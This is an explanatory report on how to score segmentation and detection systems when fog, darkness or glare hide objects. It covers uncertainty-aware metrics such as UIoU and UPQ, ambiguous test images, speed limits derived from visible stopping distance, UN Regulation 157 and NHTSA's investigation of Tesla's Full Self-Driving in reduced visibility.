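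### Credit for abstaining pixel by pixel

A negative test case is a whole image, whereas fog or darkness usually hides only part of a street. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, extended the WildDash rule to parts of images. Their dataset, Dark Zurich, includes 201 labelled night photographs. Annotators worked in two steps:

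1. They saw only the night photograph and marked every region they could identify beyond doubt. The rest became the *unidentifiable region*.
2. They received a daytime photograph taken from almost the same position and labelled what they could with its help, including parts of the unidentifiable region.

A dark patch can have the label "building" and also a mark showing that nobody could identify the building from the night picture alone. When different people annotated 20 of the images a second time, the two sets of marks agreed on 95% of the pixels.

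The score is the *uncertainty-aware IoU* (UIoU), which lets a system output "invalid" for any pixel. For one class, such as car, it counts five sets of pixels:

- TP (true positives) are car pixels that the system labels car.
- FP (false positives) are pixels of other classes that the system labels car.
- FN (false negatives) are car pixels to which the system gives another class.
- TI (true invalids) are car pixels on which the system abstains, inside the unidentifiable region.
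- FI (false invalids) are car pixels on which the system abstains, although annotators could identify them.

The formula is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

If the system never abstains, TI and FI are zero and the formula becomes the ordinary IoU. The false invalids are the main addition to the WildDash rule, which did not cover regions that people can identify. They penalize the system for abstaining in those regions.

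In this example, a car covers 1,000 pixels, 400 of them in an unidentifiable region, and four systems make no mistakes outside that region. The table compares their UIoU with their ordinary IoU, which treats an abstention as a miss, and with their IoU after the tester excludes the 400 hidden pixels.

| System | Counts | Ordinary IoU | Hidden part excluded | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the whole car correctly | TP 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
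| Abstains only on the hidden part | TP 600, TI 400 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abstains everywhere | TI 400, FI 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Calls the hidden part road | TP 600, FN 400 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Only UIoU distinguishes the system that abstains on the hidden part from the one that labels it road. Ordinary IoU gives both systems 0.6, and excluding the hidden part from scoring gives both a perfect score.

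The wrong label lowers the score for road as well as for car. The 400 pixels become false positives for road, so if the picture contains 10,000 road pixels, the UIoU for road drops from 1.0 to 0.96. A needless abstention would lower only the score for car. Sakaridis and colleagues describe the two penalties as equal, which is true for a single class but not for the mean over classes.

The score of 0.4 for abstaining everywhere looks too generous, since that system recognised nothing. In Dark Zurich, about a quarter of the labelled pixels (90.2 of 366.8 million) are in unidentifiable regions. If every class had the same share, a program that abstained on every pixel would have a mean UIoU of about 25%, close to the ordinary IoU of 28.5% for a network trained only on daytime pictures. A UIoU is therefore easier to interpret if the tester also reports how often the system abstained.

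The networks in the paper could not label a pixel "invalid", so Sakaridis and colleagues set a confidence threshold and treated every pixel below it as an abstention. They proved that some threshold gives a UIoU above the ordinary IoU if a network is always less confident on unidentifiable pixels than on identifiable ones and mislabels at least one unidentifiable pixel. In practice, the best threshold raised the scores of four networks by about 2 to 3 percentage points. But they found this threshold using the test images, whereas a developer would have to choose it beforehand.

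A daytime picture can help identify a building in a night photograph, but not a pedestrian who has since left. The annotators left pixels unlabelled when they couldn't identify them from either picture. About 12% of the roughly 417 million pixels in the 201 photographs have no label and don't count. Pixels showing hidden pedestrians, the case that matters most here, are probably over-represented among these.

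### Averaging over every threshold

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) applied the method to 4,006 photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, about 1,000 for each condition. Annotators again labelled the difficult picture on its own, then revised the labels using a clear-weather picture of the same place. They could now also use the video the difficult picture came from, which helps with moving objects because a car that is unrecognisable in one frame may be obvious a second later. Any pixel whose label changed between the two stages counts as unidentifiable, including pixels that an annotator first labelled wrongly. Annotating one picture took 3.3 hours on average.

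To avoid depending on one threshold, the score averages the UIoU over many thresholds between 0 and 1. Suppose a network correctly labels the 600 visible pixels of the car with confidence 0.9 and labels the 400 hidden ones as road with confidence 0.5.

| Threshold | Effect | UIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | No abstention | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Abstains on the hidden part | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | Abstains everywhere | 0.4 |

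The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.74. With 100% confidence everywhere, the network would have scored 0.6, so its lower confidence about the hidden part raised its score by 0.14.

Published results showed the opposite. The table shows the average UIoU of DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network. The first four columns each show a version trained only on that condition. The middle row uses the network's own confidence, the score it assigns to its chosen class. The last row instead uses perfect knowledge of which pixels were unidentifiable.

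| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| The network's own | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Perfect knowledge | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Each network's own confidence did worse than a constant 100% in 13 of 15 comparisons across three networks and five columns. A network with an additional part trained to recognise unidentifiable pixels also did worse, scoring 52.0 against 53.0 for constant confidence.

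Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that a network's score for its chosen class is a poor measure of confidence. Averaging over thresholds probably explains some of the shortfall. If the network in the example had labelled the whole car correctly with the same confidences, it would have scored 0.94. With a confidence of 1.0 on every pixel, it would have scored 1.0. It loses points because a confidence of 0.9 on a visible pixel counts as an abstention at thresholds above 0.9.

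More generally, a pixel with confidence c counts as an answer at a share c of the thresholds and as an abstention at the rest. Its expected credit is therefore roughly

c × (chance that the label is right) + (1 − c) × (chance that the pixel is unidentifiable)

This is largest when c is 1 or 0, depending on which of the two chances is greater. A network that is right nine times out of ten when it reports 0.9 can gain points by reporting 1 instead. The average therefore rewards a clear decision between answering and abstaining, and testers who also want meaningful probabilities have to measure those separately.

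Perfect knowledge added 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but only 1.5 in rain and snow. So a substantial share of this network's errors at night were in places where people couldn't identify anything either.

### Three levels of difficulty in MUSES

With countable objects, an annotator may be sure that an area consists of parked cars but not of where one ends and the next begins. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, therefore record uncertainty about the class and about the individual object. Their 2,500 driving scenes come from a normal camera, a laser scanner, a radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. Annotators labelled the camera picture alone, then revised their work with a brightened version, the laser and event data, neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place. Comparing the two stages gives each pixel a level:

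- *Not difficult* if the class and the object stayed the same.
- *Difficult instance* if the class stayed the same but the object changed or remained unknown.
- *Difficult class* if the class changed or remained unknown.

The difficult-class group contains 24.5% of all pixels, while the difficult-instance group contains only 1.5% of the pixels on countable objects.

The system under test also has to mark, for each pixel, whether its class and object labels are certain. A pixel marked uncertain becomes a wild card if the annotators also had difficulty with it, and counts as wrong if it was easy. Uncertainty about the object makes a pixel a wild card only if the class is correct. Scoring first matches outlines as usual, ignoring the wild cards, then fills the wild cards inside matched objects with the true labels. An object that remains unmatched still counts as found if wild cards cover more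 than half of it. The result is the *uncertainty-aware panoptic quality* (UPQ).

For the car with 400 hidden pixels, three of the four systems get the same score as under UIoU. The system that abstains everywhere scores 0 instead of 0.4, because wild cards cover only 40% of the car and the car counts as missed. If 600 of the 1,000 pixels were hidden, the same system would pass the halfway mark and score 0.6. A small difference in how much of an object the annotators could identify can therefore decide whether abstention earns any credit.

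Brödermann and colleagues average UPQ over 256 pairs of thresholds, 16 for the class and 16 for the object. A standard network scored 46.9% with constant full confidence and 44.3% with confidence values derived from its own outputs. With perfect knowledge of the difficulty levels, the score rose to 75.2%, and for countable objects alone from 31.3% to 71.2%. These gains are much larger than in ACDC, probably because the second stage of annotation added many objects that nobody had identified in the camera picture, and with perfect knowledge each of these counts as a success even if the network does not detect it.

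In another experiment, the choice of rule changed the same network's score by 11 points, although its output was identical. Its ordinary PQ was 58.0% against the labels made from the camera picture alone and 46.9% against the revised labels. Scoring against the first set amounts to excluding what people could not identify, and scoring against the revised set amounts to keeping every label that is true of the street.

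The difficulty levels describe the camera image, so they suit a camera-only system. Adding the other three sensors raised the ordinary PQ from 46.9% to 53.6% overall and from 39.4% to 49.7% at night. If the laser scanner clearly shows a parked car that the camera can't see, a system with both sensors shouldn't get full credit for abstaining.

### Images with more than one right answer

A set of probabilities is another possible expected output, between "person" and "cannot tell". Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image *truly ambiguous* if more than one class has a probability above zero given what the picture shows. The doubt must come from the picture itself, so even a perfectly trained expert would share it.

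Their medical example separates three situations that testers easily confuse. If an ultrasound image contains an implant that was rare in the training data, a person should label the image so that the system can learn from it. If the image is ordinary but contains too little information to decide whether the patient has cancer, the system should output a probability, which the patient can use to decide about further tests. If the picture isn't an ultrasound image at all, the system should refuse to answer. The pedestrian hidden by fog resembles the second situation, and the aquarium in WildDash belongs to the third.

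Ambiguous images are rare in ordinary test sets. Weiss and colleagues looked at the 300 pictures that a classifier was least certain about, out of 10,000 in a handwritten-digit test set, and judged only 18 to be ambiguous. So they built AmbiGuess, which generates ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, such as 4 and 9, they trained an autoencoder that compresses each picture into two numbers, and forced the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them. Points in the gap decode into pictures that are part 4 and part 9. Another part of the network estimates the probability of each class, and those probabilities become the label. For the test set, they kept only pictures whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

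They measured *top-pair accuracy*, or how often a classifier's two highest-ranked classes were exactly the two intended ones.

| Classifier's training pictures | Test pictures | Best guess right | Right class among best two | Both classes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ambiguous | Digits | 53% | 98% | 95% |
| Ordinary and ambiguous | Clothing | 51% | 94% | 87% |
| Ordinary only | Digits | 42% | 64% | 32% |
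| Ordinary only | Clothing | 32% | 49% | 14% |

When two answers are almost equally likely, we would expect the best guess to be right about half the time. The high top-pair figures show that the pictures contain consistent evidence for two classes. They don't show that people see both, because the classifiers had trained on pictures from the same generator, and the probabilities in the labels also come from a network. Kang, Feldt and Yoo's study provides more direct evidence of what people see, because its participants rated how much each picture resembled two digits.

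Weiss and colleagues also tested 16 *supervisors*, programs that monitor a network and raise an alarm when its output is probably unreliable. The supervisors that were best at detecting ambiguous pictures were worse at detecting invalid, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated ones, and vice versa. A supervisor that passes a test on pictures of aquariums and anthills may therefore still miss an ambiguous picture, such as a foggy street that could be interpreted in two ways.

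### Applying these rules to generated images

UIoU needs the true label of each pixel and a record of which pixels people can't identify. With real photographs, the record is easy to make, since annotators only have to leave blank whatever they can't identify. Finding the true labels of pixels hidden by darkness takes a second photograph and hours of work, and those labels remain incomplete for anything that moves.

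With synthetic fog or a rendered scene, the tester knows exactly where every labelled object is, including the pedestrian that no daytime photograph could have revealed, but nobody has recorded which objects are still identifiable. The calculations of contrast and visible fraction can settle the clear cases. People have to judge the rest, but they don't need to draw outlines because these already exist.

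One efficient way would be to show each person the foggiest copy first, then progressively clearer ones, and record the fog density at which they first correctly name the object at a marked spot. A single session then covers every fog density, and nobody sees the clear photograph before the foggy copies.

In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) scored segmentation systems on real photographs and altered Cityscapes images. The altered images included 308 with artificial lens flare and 656 with an inserted object, such as an animal, from outside the 19 classes. They excluded pixels behind the brightest part of a flare from scoring, so a system that confidently reported a clear road there was not penalized. They could have accepted either the original label or low confidence, since they had both the original images' labels and the position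 of the flare.

For the inserted objects, they did require low confidence. The winning system was less confident on a pixel of an unfamiliar object than on an ordinary pixel about 98% of the time, averaged over the generated pictures and a set of real ones. Across all submissions, however, skill at detecting unfamiliar objects was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with accuracy and well-judged confidence on ordinary pixels. One version of the winning system was the best of its family at detecting unfamiliar objects, but its confidence was the least reliable elsewhere. Results on inserted objects are therefore a poor guide to whether a system would abstain sensibly in fog.

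Obstacles need different treatment from fog. If a tester pastes a van in front of the pedestrian, the pixels show a van, so the correct class is "van" rather than "person" or "cannot tell", even though the simulator still has a pedestrian at that position. The same applies to bounding boxes, because a detector that had to abstain about the space behind every parked vehicle would abstain in almost every street. Glare hides the pedestrian without showing any other object from the list of classes, so the tester can use the same rule as for fog.

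If a generative model is asked to add fog to an image and the pedestrian is no longer visible, the fog may be hiding them or the model may have erased them. "Cannot tell" is a reasonable output in either case, but the tester can no longer accept "person" as the true label without first comparing the image with its seed, and thick fog may make that comparison impossible.

All of these scores except BRAVO's require an explicit choice between answering and abstaining, which most object detectors can't express. A tester could ask for an additional map of the areas the system considers unreadable and transfer the UIoU formula from pixels to objects:

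(found + rightly flagged) / (found + rightly flagged + false alarms + missed + needlessly flagged)

When people can't identify an object, the correct output is to flag its position as unreadable. In FogDrive's dense fog, the detector trained on clear scenes found 25% of the labelled vehicles, and a rough estimate put 15% to 36% of the labels at distances where almost no contrast remains. Assuming the detector found none of those distant vehicles, flagging them all would have raised the share it handled correctly from 25% to between 40% and 61%. To stop it from flagging the whole picture, the tester has to include enough clear or lightly foggy scenes in which flagging a visible vehicle counts as an error.

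## What should the whole vehicle do when its camera cannot see?

Testers cannot fairly require a detector to find a pedestrian who has left no trace in the picture, but the same picture can be a fair test of the whole vehicle. Suppose visibility in fog is 50 m, a pedestrian is crossing the road 60 m ahead, and the car is travelling at 80 km/h. The car needs about 72 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian even if the detector found them at that moment. The mistake was driving too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road.

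This kind of expected answer also requires less information, because "slow down" is right whether or not anyone is standing in the fog. The tester only needs to know how far the camera can see, which the fog program's settings determine.

### Stopping within the visible distance

A car at speed v covers a distance v·t during the reaction time t, before the brakes take effect. Braking at a constant deceleration a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The car can stop within the visible distance d if

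v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest speed that meets this condition:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

With d = 50 m, t = 1 s and a = 5 m/s², this is √525 − 5 = 17.9 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The table repeats the calculation for fog densities from the datasets described earlier, and for a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s².

| Visibility | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, slippery road | Expected of a car at 80 km/h on a dry road |
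|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 129 km/h | 103 km/h | Carry on |
| 100 m | 97 km/h | 78 km/h | Carry on |
| 75 m | 82 km/h | 66 km/h | Carry on |
| 50 m | 64 km/h | 52 km/h | Slow to 64 km/h |
| 30 m | 47 km/h | 39 km/h | Slow to 47 km/h |

These speeds assume that the car detects everything up to the visibility distance and nothing beyond it. In the 50 m fog, the pedestrian in a dark coat fell to 5% contrast at 39 m. If the car can detect them only from there, its limit is 55 km/h, and at 64 km/h it would still be moving at 38 km/h when it reached them. A weak detector that needs to be within 25 m limits the car to 42 km/h, while one that reliably detects very faint shapes allows a higher speed than the table gives. The value of d should be the distance at which the system reliably detects the hardest object it has to stop for, and the visibility distance is only a first estimate of it.

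### A regulation built on the same calculation

UN Regulation 157, from the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane until it asks the driver to take over. Its January 2023 text requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or road user at any speed up to its maximum. The manufacturer declares the sensors' forward detection range, and the regulation sets a minimum range for each maximum speed, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². The last two columns below are calculated from the stopping formula.

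| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Range needed with a 1 s reaction | Reaction time the minimum range leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 44 m | 1.1 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 57 m | 0.6 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 105 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 167 m | 0.5 s |

A reaction time of half a second is plausible for software, which can react faster than a person. But a tester who assumes a full second would fail a car for driving at 70 km/h with a range of 50 m, which the regulation allows. The tester should set the reaction time and deceleration in the test's specification before looking at any results.

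When a car cannot achieve these ranges and decelerations, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability, so that the car can stop within the distance it can detect.

### Turning the behaviour into a test answer

Wotawa and colleagues accepted an error message as the right response to a black image. A vehicle has several possible responses, and most of them require more than an image.

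| Expected behaviour | What the tester checks | What the test needs besides one image |
|---|---|---|
| Report reduced visibility | A warning, or an estimated detection range | The true fog density |
| Treat the hidden area as unknown | The system does not mark that area as free road | Access to the map used for planning |
| Slow down | The requested speed is at most the calculated limit | The car's speed and braking ability |
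| Hand over to the driver | The request comes early enough | A sequence of images and an assumed driver reaction |
| Stop | The car comes to rest in a suitable place | A simulation or a test track |

Regulation 157 contains versions of most of these. The system must recognise conditions that reduce its detection range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, returning control to the driver or not switching on. If conditions no longer allow it to operate during a journey, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must perform a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure for limiting the danger to everyone involved.

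The car still needs to slow down when it hands control to the driver. Suppose the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. With t = 3 s and 50 m of visibility, the formula gives a limit of 43 km/h instead of 64. The regulation also requires the handover request to become more insistent after at most four seconds. In that time a car at 64 km/h covers 72 m, more than the 50 m that was visible when the request began.

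The vehicle can respond only if the system notices that its view has worsened. Regulation 157 requires continual self-checks, such as confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the start of the journey. This would reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor, but a car that passed in sunshine would still pass after entering fog an hour later. A stronger check would keep comparing the distances at which the system detects lane markings and other vehicles with those expected in clear air. Empty roads are difficult for any such method because they offer few distant objects to detect even on a clear day.

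Generated fog suits this test because the tester knows the true density and can compare it with the system's estimate. Overestimating visibility should count as a worse error than underestimating it. If the true visibility is 50 m and the system estimates 40 m, the car drives at 56 km/h and loses a little time. If the system estimates 75 m, the car drives at 82 km/h, and when an obstacle appears at 50 m, the car hits it at 57 km/h.

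A car that always drives very slowly would pass every test in fog, so the test set also needs clear and slightly hazy pictures where the car is expected to drive normally.

### What a single picture leaves out

A still image does not show how fast the vehicle is moving. With 50 m of visibility, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h does not need to slow down, but one at 100 km/h should brake. A test case for slowing down therefore has to include the speed along with the image and the expected output.

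A car that enters a fog bank with 50 m of visibility at 100 km/h is already going too fast, and no reaction inside the fog can undo that. To slow to 64 km/h by the edge, it has to recognise the bank about 73 m before reaching it. A test image taken from clear air, with the fog bank ahead and nothing near the car hidden, may therefore be more useful than one taken inside the fog.

The formula also assumes that whatever is ahead stands still. If a car 50 m away is approaching at the same speed and doesn't brake, both cars use up that distance. The first car can then be going no faster than 36 km/h if it is to stop by the time they meet, and the other car will still hit it. Regulation 157 largely avoids this case because it allows the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions.

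Other sensors can also change how fast the car should drive. The regulation sets its ranges for the whole sensing system and doesn't require a camera. If radar reliably detects stopped cars in fog at 100 m, a car on a motorway could reasonably drive faster than its camera alone would justify. If the radar detects people less reliably than cars, the car's speed on a city street should still depend on how far away it can detect a pedestrian. A foggy camera image alone is therefore not enough to fairly judge the speed of a car that has both sensors.

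### People behind obstacles

Choosing a safe speed is harder near a parked van than in fog, because the road ahead may be clear for 100 m while someone hidden by the van could step out 10 m in front of the car. The safe speed then depends on how quickly that person could enter the car's path.

Suppose they need τ seconds to get from the edge of the van into the path. If the car is closer than v·τ when they appear, it passes before they arrive, ignoring its length. If it is farther away, it has to be able to stop. The worst case is a distance of exactly v·τ, where stopping requires v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·τ. Dividing by v and rearranging gives

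v ≤ 2a · (τ − t)

With a gap of 2 m between the van and the car's path, a person walking at 5 km/h takes about τ = 1.44 s to cross it. For a car that reacts in t = 1 s and brakes at a = 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h. A car that reacts in half a second could drive at 34 km/h. If the person runs at 10 km/h, τ drops to 0.72 s, and a car that takes one second to react has no safe speed.

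A workable requirement has to state which hidden people and movements the car must allow for, because city traffic would come to a halt if every car had to assume a running child behind each parked vehicle. Regulation 157 sets such limits. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid an "unobstructed" pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds it only needs strategies for reducing the potential for a collision. The car must also avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in from another lane, if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s and the gap is large enough. Outside these limits the system must still try to minimise the risk, and it may not simply switch itself off.

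Like the human-tolerated range, these conditions set how much evidence a system must get before a failure counts against it. They also affect what a tester may conclude from an edited picture. If the tester pastes a van in front of a crossing pedestrian, the pedestrian is no longer unobstructed, so the strict requirement no longer applies. A fair test could still check whether the car approaches the van more slowly than it would approach an open pavement.

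### Newer rules without numbers

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the website Connected Automated Driving. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft contained general requirements, such as not causing a collision, but no quantitative ones. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of a companion regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

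Without a table like the one in Regulation 157, the tester has to work out what a careful driver would do with 50 m of visibility. The stopping formula gives one defensible answer, because a careful driver should be able to stop within the visible road. But the tester would have to choose the reaction time and deceleration, and a manufacturer could dispute both.

### The investigation of Tesla's software

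After real crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has had to decide what to expect of a car in poor visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras because Tesla began removing radar from this task in 2021.

The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The notice covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and in it NHTSA asked whether the system could "detect and respond appropriately" to reduced visibility. That wording does not specify what an appropriate response is.

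In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). By then the case covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal and one with an injury. The expected behaviour had also become more specific. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether FSD can detect that its view has degraded and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor conditions, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla began updating this detection in June 2024, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

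The new wording requires the system to detect when its view is poor and to give a person time to act. It doesn't require the camera to find a car hidden by dust, although the agency records that in several crashes FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla could reply that drivers can see fog for themselves and must supervise anyway. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, likewise accepts that a system may not recognise some conditions and expects the driver to stay in control. But a driver doesn't know how much the camera has lost, particularly in glare, which can affect the eye and the lens differently. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD.

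The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. Wipers may clear rain, and a different exposure may deal with a bright light. Under this definition, a generated picture of glare is a poor test if the car's camera would have adjusted its exposure. NHTSA notes that Tesla told investors in 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the software works from the sensor's raw measurements, as the name suggests, an ordinary image file with saturated pixels may lack information that the real car would have.

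Much of what NHTSA requested is what a tester would need in order to write expected behaviours:

- how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to alert the driver and to disengage, and whether it brakes or steers before it does;
- how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity of each condition;
- how often its detection of poor visibility is right, misses a real case or raises a false alarm, and what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking.

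The last item matters because developers can reduce false braking by making the system less sensitive, which may make it miss more real fog. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. An alert can come on time and still fail if the driver doesn't notice it, so a test of handover has to include a person.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the unnecessary braking. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the agency had closed the case or that Tesla had issued a recall.
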